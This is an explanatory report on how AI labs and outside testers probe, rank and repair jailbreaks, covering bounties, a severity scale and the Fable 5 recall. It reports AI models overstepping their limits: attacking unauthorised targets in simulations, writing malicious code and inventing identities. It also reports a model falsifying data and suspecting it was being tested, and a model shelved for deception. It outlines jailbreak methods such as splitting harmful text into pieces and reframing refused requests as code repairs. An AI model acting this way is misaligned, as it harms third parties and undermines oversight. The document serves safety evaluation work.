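SecureBio's results were more mixed. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also blocked 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. The 82.9% refusal rate is far below the 99.8% that OpenAI measured on severe requests, but the two organisations used different questions and different criteria for what Astra should refuse. OpenAI may mean to allow some of the answers that SecureBio counted against Astra. Such a disagreement is useful because it gives the lab a list of specific requests on which to reconsider its policy.

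Outsiders also tested whether Astra would do harm without a malicious user. OpenAI had built a test of this after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. In the test, models attempted extremely difficult hacking exercises, and the surrounding infrastructure contained a planted, easier target that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra attacked it in none.

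The UK AI Security Institute tested for a similar fault and got a different result. In its simulation, Astra was working on a difficult hacking exercise, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project or invented identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

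Nothing real was at risk, and Astra often suspected this, so the institute couldn't tell whether Astra would do the same outside a simulation. But OpenAI's in-house test, with its score of zero, had clearly not covered the whole problem, and OpenAI warns that the test used only two planted services. OpenAI released Astra with a monitoring system that can pause or end a conversation if the model appears to be exceeding its instructions, but the system doesn't cover every way of connecting to the model.

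Some tests need equipment that outsiders don't have. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a criminal might do with the downloaded files. Few organisations could repeat this experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. It changed the retraining process in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting others. This kind of review can find errors in the reasoning, but it relies on the lab to run the experiment honestly.

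### What government institutes receive

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, often get more access than private firms. In OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company describes what the UK institute had when it tested the biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released
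- helpful-only models
- OpenAI's internal policies on biological misuse
- the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- the option of having single layers switched off, along with account bans.

Each of these kinds of access saves testers time. With the policy text, they know exactly where the boundary is. With the monitor's reasoning, they can see why it missed one attack and caught another. Switching off one layer lets them study the next without having to get past the first.

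The work began in May 2025 and continued through both launches, in July and August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again, with meetings roughly every week. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product's code, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of the classifiers. The institute also found routes by which harmful text could enter or leave the product without passing through moderation, which testing the model or the classifier alone would not have revealed.

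By the end, the institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many moderation flags during development. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would probably be banned before finding one. This is plausible, but bans were turned off during the test, so nobody checked whether they would have come in time or whether an attacker could have continued with new accounts.

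CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows why a team needs more than one kind of expert. CAISI found two ordinary software flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. The flaws seemed useless at first because of the product's other protections, but CAISI combined them with a prompt injection, and the whole attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had early access to the agent but did this testing on the released version, which customers were already using.

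Anthropic has a similar arrangement with both institutes. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the institutes found universal jailbreaks that hid harmful text by breaking it into innocent-looking pieces. They also built a system that automatically improved a weak jailbreak until it was universal. Anthropic used both findings to strengthen its filters.

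Access like this makes testers more productive, so their findings overstate what an ordinary criminal could do in the same time. For a launch decision, it is better to overestimate that threat than to underestimate it.

### GPT-5.5 and the repair that nobody could check

Finding a jailbreak before launch is useful only if there is time to fix it and test again. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the model's safeguards the company's strongest to date.

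The UK institute's experts nevertheless developed their universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. It obtained forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Because the requests came from OpenAI, the content was forbidden by the company's own standards.

OpenAI's description and the institute's result can both be true, because safeguards can be better than any the company had built before and still fail in an afternoon.

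Because of the configuration problem that The Decoder reported, the institute couldn't establish whether OpenAI's later updates worked. The updates may have stopped the attack completely, or only the exact form the institute had reported.

To retest a repair, testers should replay the original attack and try variations on it. The lab should then give the same experts more time to look for a way around the repair, and check that the system still answers harmless requests. Before any of this, the lab should confirm that it is testing the system it plans to launch. It can do this in minutes by sending a few requests that each layer should block and checking that each layer blocks them.

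Configuration problems are common enough to justify testing the release candidate. The unmoderated routes in the GPT-5 tests were configuration faults. After Astra's launch, OpenAI corrected its published scores on a set of medical questions because it had set up the test incorrectly. A similar mistake in a safeguard test would be more serious because it can leave a known attack open.

### How long testers get

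Most of the published testing periods last a week or two. The table draws mainly on *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked. The Astra figure comes from OpenAI.

| Model | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
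| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days |

Many of these tests measured a model's abilities or honesty rather than its safeguards, and several testers had an earlier checkpoint instead of the final model. Even so, testing periods haven't grown longer as models have become more capable and harder to test.

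The same list gives some idea of how much each company discloses. It includes only models for which someone published a testing period. Eight entries are for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and one for Google DeepMind, which gave outsiders access to a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024. None are for Meta, xAI or any Chinese lab. A company missing from the list may still have had outside testing, but a buyer can't easily find out how long it lasted.

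Testers have objected that a few days is too little time. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much longer to develop the experiments. It had three days to test Astra and could read the model's reasoning for only two of them. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Because Apollo had so little time to investigate this, it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

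A short testing period also tends to miss new attacks, because testers who know they have three days will try the methods they already have. Three days would have been enough to find the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, but not for Trajectory Labs to adapt its attack to Fable 5.

The labs mainly reply that a single test before launch is the wrong thing to measure. OpenAI argues that continuing collaborations go deeper and yield more than one-off evaluations, and says Astra's private testers can refine their methods by working on several launches. Anthropic has conceded part of the criticism. It described the arrangements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice", and after Fable 5's recall it promised some government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities, according to Quartz (2026).

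OpenAI's argument is convincing for safeguards, which often exist before the model does. The UK institute spent about three months testing GPT-5's safeguards because it could start with prototypes. The argument is much less convincing for the model itself, because experience with an older model doesn't reveal what a new one will do, and a fault that testers find after launch can't affect the decision to launch.

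### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. Its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, as miclchen notes. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 20 weekdays before the release. The UK institute had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

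California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators or to give evaluators a minimum amount of time, so a company could comply by reporting that nobody outside had tested the model.

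### When results change a release

The company makes the final decision. For Astra, OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, which included details too useful to attackers to publish. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. At Anthropic, specialists document their findings and collect comments from colleagues before an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the decision.

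Bad results change the terms of a launch more often than they prevent it. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with a near-total block on biology questions. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in the summer while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. It warned ordinary users to expect interruptions to legitimate work.

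Sometimes a lab does withhold a model. Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

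Anthropic went further that month, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of all new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

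## Finding and ranking jailbreaks after launch

Once a model is released, far more people attack it than any lab could hire, and most who succeed have no reason to tell the lab. The lab therefore has to search its own records, follow what people post, keep attacking the model and persuade outsiders to report what they find. It also has to rank the findings, because Anthropic, for one, thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

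### Traffic and accounts

Classifiers that run during a conversation have to be quick. Anthropic also runs more powerful ones offline to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks in past conversations. These can reveal a technique that nobody has reported, but a jailbreak that is disguised well enough will fool both kinds of classifier.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 contain a successful jailbreak. If the offline classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, reviewers receive 90 real jailbreaks and about 10,000 false alarms.

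Looking at whole accounts helps because someone developing a jailbreak usually fails many times first. At the same false alarm rate, an ordinary user with 50 conversations has only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of collecting three or more flags, if the errors are independent. The errors aren't independent for security professionals, whose daily work looks like an attack. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers vetted security teams three levels of access with fewer blocks. Once these teams have identified themselves, repeated flags from other accounts also become more informative.

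Account investigations also show what criminals do. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a September 2026 report with case studies from eight months of operations that its investigators disrupted. But investigators can easily miss someone who uses a jailbreak once or spreads the work over many accounts, and some of the misuse they find doesn't involve a jailbreak.

Some business customers don't allow the lab to keep their conversations. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. This lets the lab detect some misuse without storing conversations, but when a new jailbreak is discovered, the lab can't search those customers' past conversations for earlier uses of it.

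### Public posts, partners and the lab's own attackers

Some jailbreakers publish their work for the credit, but anyone who wants to keep using a jailbreak has good reason not to post it. Anthropic has outside vendors watch public forums and black markets for new techniques. A public post can save the lab weeks of searching, but everyone else can learn the method from it too. Many posts are of little use, because a screenshot may show only facts that anyone could find with a search engine.

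Partner companies and government institutes send fewer reports, usually with better evidence. Amazon researchers found the bypass that led to Fable 5's recall in June 2026. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic planned to keep working with the UK AI Security Institute on the model's safeguards after launch. These experts are good at finding difficult attacks, but they can't tell the lab which attacks criminals are using.

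Anthropic has also promised to notify US government counterparts of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards with them for testing. It is creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

The lab's own red team continues after launch and can now try every technique that has surfaced anywhere. 0DIN, an outside bounty programme for AI flaws, similarly tests each model against everything that has worked before. According to its article *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, 0DIN had eleven findings for Fable 5 before the recall made news. The count doesn't show how many were dangerous. Like any regression test, retesting known attacks also misses new kinds of attack.

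A lab can use the overlap between two channels to estimate how much both have missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose traffic review has found 40 distinct techniques, outsiders have reported 30, and 12 are on both lists. Then

total in circulation ≈ 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The lab knows of 58 techniques, so about 42 remain unknown. The true number is probably higher, because both channels tend to find the same easy techniques and so overlap more than the estimate assumes. Anthropic could collect the data for such an estimate, since one stated aim of its biology bounty is to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

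### What the bounties pay for

A bounty gives people who would otherwise keep quiet a reason to report. The labs' programmes cover much less than the word suggests.

| Programme | What qualifies | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, from March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaked proprietary information, ways around account controls | No amount in the announcement | Anyone who applies |
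| OpenAI GPT-5.5 biology bounty, from April 2026 | One prompt that gets answers to all five test questions | $25,000, later $50,000 | Vetted applicants |
| Anthropic's standing biology bounty | A new universal jailbreak that yields detailed answers | $35,000 | Accepted applicants |
| Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5, from July 2026 | Possible cyber jailbreaks | No amount in the announcement | Security researchers |

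OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks from its Safety Bug Bounty at launch. The programme mainly covers faults in agents, such as a prompt injection that makes someone's browser agent leak private data. It complements an older bounty for conventional security flaws, and staff can move reports between the two.

The Safety Bug Bounty also covers ways to evade a suspension or ban, which makes sense because OpenAI relies heavily on bans to stop biological misuse.

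OpenAI rewards reports of a prompt injection only if it works at least 50% of the time. This keeps staff from spending time on flukes, but the threshold is too high for attacks that a criminal can send in bulk. If an attacker emailed an injection that works 10% of the time to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail, it would hijack about 100 agents. OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy.

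OpenAI runs separate private programmes for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI could also give smaller awards for partial success. Only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, the company's coding application, was in scope, so an unsuccessful search would provide little evidence about other products.

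The earlier GPT-5 bounty had ten questions, and OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered them with several jailbreaks. The number of questions makes a large difference. If an attack only just meets FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak and the questions are independent, it will answer

- all five in 0.75^5 ≈ 24% of runs
- all ten in 0.75^10 ≈ 6% of runs.

Retries make passing more likely. Over five runs of the five-question test, the same attack has about a 74% chance of passing at least once.

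In July, OpenAI (2026) made the GPT-5.5 bounty an ongoing programme, added GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000. It did not mention a winner in the announcement. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had won or because it wanted to attract better testers, and these two explanations would have very different implications for GPT-5.5.

Anthropic has also raised its maximum reward, from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Its current terms, in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, offer up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Paying for each new technique is better than paying only the first person to succeed, because the second may have found a different weakness. Accepted testers also get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers.

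The most informative published result comes from a 2025 contest in which Anthropic's defence failed. The contest had eight levels of questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system. Four teams shared $55,000. One passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another with a borderline-universal one, and two with several separate jailbreaks.

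These programmes don't cover every dangerous jailbreak. The GAO's investigators, for example, got a chatbot to help plan a car bombing, which is neither a biological nor a cyber jailbreak. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its ordinary security bounty and asks people to email them instead, and its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* form is for universal biology jailbreaks. An email address lets people report other jailbreaks but gives skilled outsiders little reason to spend a week looking for them.

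### Secrecy and protection for testers

OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for the GPT-5.5 bounty covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic lets participants say that its programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to publish a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

Software companies often accept researchers publishing a vulnerability once a fix is out, and researchers build their reputations on these publications. Jailbreaks are harder to publish safely because one that no longer works on the lab's own model may still work on a competitor's. That justifies withholding the prompts, but not the number of jailbreaks testers found, how serious they were or how long the repairs took. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reserves evidence that is too dangerous to publish for controlled review by authorised people, which sets a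 useful precedent.

Tests by researchers outside a bounty program look like misuse, so the company can close their accounts or take legal action against them for breaking its terms. Even asking a model for research on jailbreaks can trigger its safeguards. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a request to Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks that the older Opus 4.8 answered instead.

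*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes two commitments for AI companies. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith, public-interest researchers from legal action if they followed established rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from termination. The most important condition is that the company shouldn't have sole discretion to decide who is acting in good faith. Meta had reserved that power, and so had Anthropic, whose security bounty policy contains such a clause.

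Companies reasonably worry that criminals who get caught will claim to be researchers, so blanket immunity for researchers would be a mistake. But an independent body could register researchers before they start testing and hear appeals when a company bans one. Without a safeguard like this, a lab can stop the people best placed to embarrass it from testing its product.

### From a report to a confirmed jailbreak

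A triage team first has to reproduce the report in a new conversation, with the same model, settings and tools. One success isn't enough when the model's answers vary. For example, staff could apply OpenAI's 50% rule by trying each injection ten times and accepting it if at least five attempts work. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would still qualify about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail to qualify about 17% of the time. With 100 attempts, both error rates fall to 3% or less.

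Next, the team checks that the alarming text didn't come from a fallback model or from the reporter's own prompt. It can usually check both in the lab's logs, if the lab has kept them.

The team then judges the harm. Specialists check whether the model's answer violates the policy and whether it is correct. If the answer is an exploit, they run it in an isolated test environment. They should also try the technique on harder requests, because responsible reporters often demonstrate it on something harmless. Finally, they merge duplicates and rank the rest.

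### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Until recently, labs had no common way to rank jailbreaks. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a shared scale, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which has four axes. It is developing the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
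| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

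Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve two kinds of expertise that are easy to confuse. Capability gain depends on how much hacking skill the model's output replaces, so it drops if the model produces many false leads that only an expert could sort out. Ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models.

The scoring works as follows:

1. Score capability gain. If it is zero, stop and rate the finding CJS-0.
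2. Otherwise, score the other three axes and add up all four scores. The total gives a provisional level from 0 to 4.
3. Raise the level if the calculation seems to understate the real risk. Nobody may lower it.

The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while help with a database attack that common tutorials already teach is CJS-0.

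Anthropic lists three reasons for raising a jailbreak's level. A single output may be dangerous enough on its own, such as one that identifies a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. The lab may have no quick way to fix the jailbreak. Or the jailbreak may become much worse when combined with other unfixed findings.

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a CJS-4 is 125 times as serious as a CJS-1, so an average of the levels would be meaningless. Adding the axes makes sense on such a scale if each score is roughly a logarithm, because adding logarithms multiplies the quantities behind them:

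log(gain × breadth × ease × reach) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(reach),

where reach stands for how many attackers can obtain the technique. But a logarithm of 0 represents a factor of 1, so a famous, easy and useless jailbreak would still collect points on the other axes. The rule that zero capability gain ends the scoring prevents this.

### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a critical flaw in Log4j, a logging component that a huge number of Java programs use. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds the flaw that month, and assumes no other tool or model could. The capability gain is large, so the scoring continues.

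If the technique finds only this flaw, it scores 0 for breadth, but the graders still add its points for ease and discoverability. They can raise the level even if the total is modest, because a new critical flaw in such common software is Anthropic's first reason for doing so.

If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, the finding is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but the rating differs because other tools can now find the flaw too. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent this, since it restricts the graders' discretion within one assessment, and a later assessment starts from a new baseline.

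This is the right way to judge an output, but it can badly underrate a technique. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, which is already public, might also get it to find a flaw that nobody knows about. If the graders look only at the example in the report, they will give the technique a zero without finding out. They should test it on something harder before scoring it, as OpenAI did when it tried jailbreaks for Astra on ExploitBench.

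### Who should do the grading

Capability gain is the most important axis and the hardest to judge. Graders need hacking expertise, access to competitors' models and enough time to repeat the task on them. They also have to decide what counts as already available to attackers. If two companies' models both give the same dangerous help, each company can score its own jailbreak as zero because the other model gives that help too. This is correct for a single attacker, who gains nothing from a second model, but it would leave both weaknesses open.

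The developer has the logs and can act fastest, so it has to make the first assessment. It also has an interest in a low score. The rule against lowering a level offers limited protection because it applies only after someone has scored the axes, so a developer that wants a lower level can give fewer points for capability gain.

It helps to get an outside opinion on a jailbreak. According to Willison's weblog (2026), Anthropic showed the government's report on the Fable 5 jailbreak to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and asked for her appraisal. She wasn't paid, but Anthropic chose her. It would be better for an independent group to regrade a random sample of findings, including those rated zero, and publish how often it disagreed with the original ratings.

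Resilient Cyber argues that an independent standards body should own the scale, and suggests OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities called AIVSS. A founding member of AIVSS wrote the article and acknowledges the bias. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also represented in AIVSS, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not eliminate it.

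Resilient Cyber's second criticism is that the CJS axes ignore whether anyone is exploiting a jailbreak and what the affected system does. They would give a jailbreak the same score in a customer service chatbot as in an agent that controls a company's servers. CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws that inspired Anthropic's draft, has the same omission. For years, US government agencies set repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores. A federal directive has since replaced that approach with a decision procedure that considers both exploitation and what the affected computer does.

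Anthropic's response plan puts a jailbreak in the most severe class if, for example, it is being actively used against power grids or banks. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for jailbreaks in that class as soon as it confirms their severity. A company that builds on the model still has to work out what a jailbreak could do in its own product.

### Harms outside cybersecurity

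Biology fits the four axes fairly well, except that capability gain is even harder to check. A grader can run an exploit on a test machine but should not make a pathogen to test whether instructions work. Breadth also needs a wider definition, because the CJS scale counts only offensive cyber tasks and would give no extra points to a technique that also works for biology. In FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, many of the universal jailbreaks that an expert built worked in three or more of five areas of misuse, while most of those from random search worked in only one.

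0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a more general scale, rating a technique from 0 to 10 by how many models and vendors it affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are. It can rank the same finding very differently from CJS. A technique that gets the same help from every company's model has a wide impact on 0DIN's scale, but that help may count for little under CJS because it is available elsewhere. 0DIN's ranking is more useful for coordinating repairs across the industry. However, its automated test for one biological weapon gives points for expected content, so an answer can score well and still be wrong.

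For other harms, capability gain is the wrong measure. A sexual image of a child is harmful whether or not another tool could have made it. A chatbot that encourages suicide harms the user without giving them any new capability. Capability gain is also a poor measure for prompt injection, because the attacker gets the victim's data or money instead of expertise.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) uses an agent's logs to grade the worst action the agent took. At the most severe level, L6, the agent sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the record of sending it. In one set of tests, a defence had an attack success rate of zero, but the grades showed that it had still let an agent act outside its permitted scope. AI judges mostly ranked actions in the same order as the program that computes the grades, but they tended to miss chains of actions that got worse step by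 step.

Grading what happened works well after an incident but is less useful for a new report, where the worst action so far may be a harmless demonstration. A lab therefore needs both kinds of judgement, and its triage team still has to decide whether to handle a hijacked email agent before a CJS-2 finding.

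## Fixing a reported jailbreak: the recall of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to fix a reported jailbreak while a US government order kept its newest model offline. Few fixes will happen under that kind of pressure, but this one is unusually well documented. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the hours before the shutdown, and Anthropic has published its own account of the order and the fix.

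| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| Within days | A jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claims to have broken Fable 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have found a bypass |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The government's export control order reaches Anthropic |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
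| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

### The claims by Pliny the Liberator

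Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions by using several AI agents to prompt it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny's screenshots appeared to show useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also released what was supposedly the model's system prompt, which Anthropic doesn't treat as a secret.

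Anthropic denied that this was a real bypass. It said the method only got the model to continue after it had refused, a weakness of nearly all language models, while the classifiers that guard against the worst harms kept running. According to Anthropic, some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and the rest contained general information that was already public. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the safeguards.

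The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Persuading a model not to refuse defeats one layer of the safeguards, and many people would call that a jailbreak. Anthropic reserves the word for attacks that also get past the classifiers and give real help with something dangerous.

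Screenshots aren't enough to establish whether Pliny managed that. Anthropic's denial is plausible, but it relies on conversation logs that only Anthropic can read. An outside grader with access to those logs could have checked the denial.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon report for Anthropic, described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when they asked for that instead. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps.

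A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so a request for repairs can also help an attacker. Someone with a copy of another organisation's code could ask for a corrected version, compare the two, and look for the flaw in the lines that changed. They would still have to work out how to exploit it.

According to Anthropic, in one case the model also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only test scripts, but the two can be nearly the same, because the most direct way to test whether a fix stops an attack is to run the attack.

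Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. That would make the finding a CJS-0 on the severity scale Anthropic later proposed.

The comparison is strong evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new, but much weaker evidence about the technique, because it covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers chose. A model may find a publicly known flaw because it was in the training data, and a planted flaw may be easier to spot than a real one.

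In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi proposed an experiment that would avoid this problem. It would use real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is would attack the software using Fable 5 and the reported technique, and the result would be compared with attempts using Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If Fable failed on 20 such programs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would be about 14%. Twenty programs would therefore be enough to rule out frequent success, but not occasional success.

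### The government's concern

Officials worried about the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos 5, a model Anthropic itself had judged too dangerous for general release. White House adviser David Sacks described the Amazon finding as a jailbreak of those guardrails, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused.

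Accounts of the day differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. An official said talks had already gone on for hours that morning. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

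Officials also reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear and that, according to Anthropic, the White House never raised it with the company.

### Was the order proportionate?

Most of the outside experts who commented thought the order was excessive. Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to reverse it. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good" at it. Most of them hadn't read the Amazon report, but Moussouris had and reached the same conclusion.

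Critics also objected to the procedure. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some frontier models might need export restrictions, but wanted a transparent process with consistent standards. The head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law didn't require it (S&P Global, 2026).

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* was more sympathetic to the government. It pointed out that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too risky to release. It argued that if the safeguards are easy to bypass, the public version could pose much the same risk, and that governments intervene over risks of that size in other industries. The argument is sound, but it depends on the safeguards being easy to bypass. Amazon's researchers had shown that Fable would do one borderline task, which is far from showing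 that an attacker could use it like Mythos.

On the published evidence, the order went much further than the finding justified. It also covered Mythos 5, even though its approved users already faced fewer safeguards. It put the UK AI Security Institute's access at risk while the institute was still looking for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could make labs less open with the government about future models.

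Anthropic could probably have handled the report better too. thezvi considers the government's case absurd but still thinks the company should have taken Fable 5 down while it argued, because refusing the White House was bound to go badly. Anthropic could also have done something less drastic than a shutdown and blocked a whole category of requests, as it had done with biology at launch. It could have sent all requests to repair code to Opus 4.8 for a few days while it investigated. Programmers would have been annoyed, but they could still have used Fable 5 for other work.

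### How a lab repairs a jailbreak

The repair itself can follow a fairly standard procedure:

1. Reproduce the attack on the live system and record how often it works.
2. Give the same task to other models to see what the attack adds, and try the technique on harder tasks.
3. Train a new classifier on variants of the attack and on harmless lookalikes.
4. Retest with the original attack and with variants that the team kept out of training.
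5. Measure how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks.
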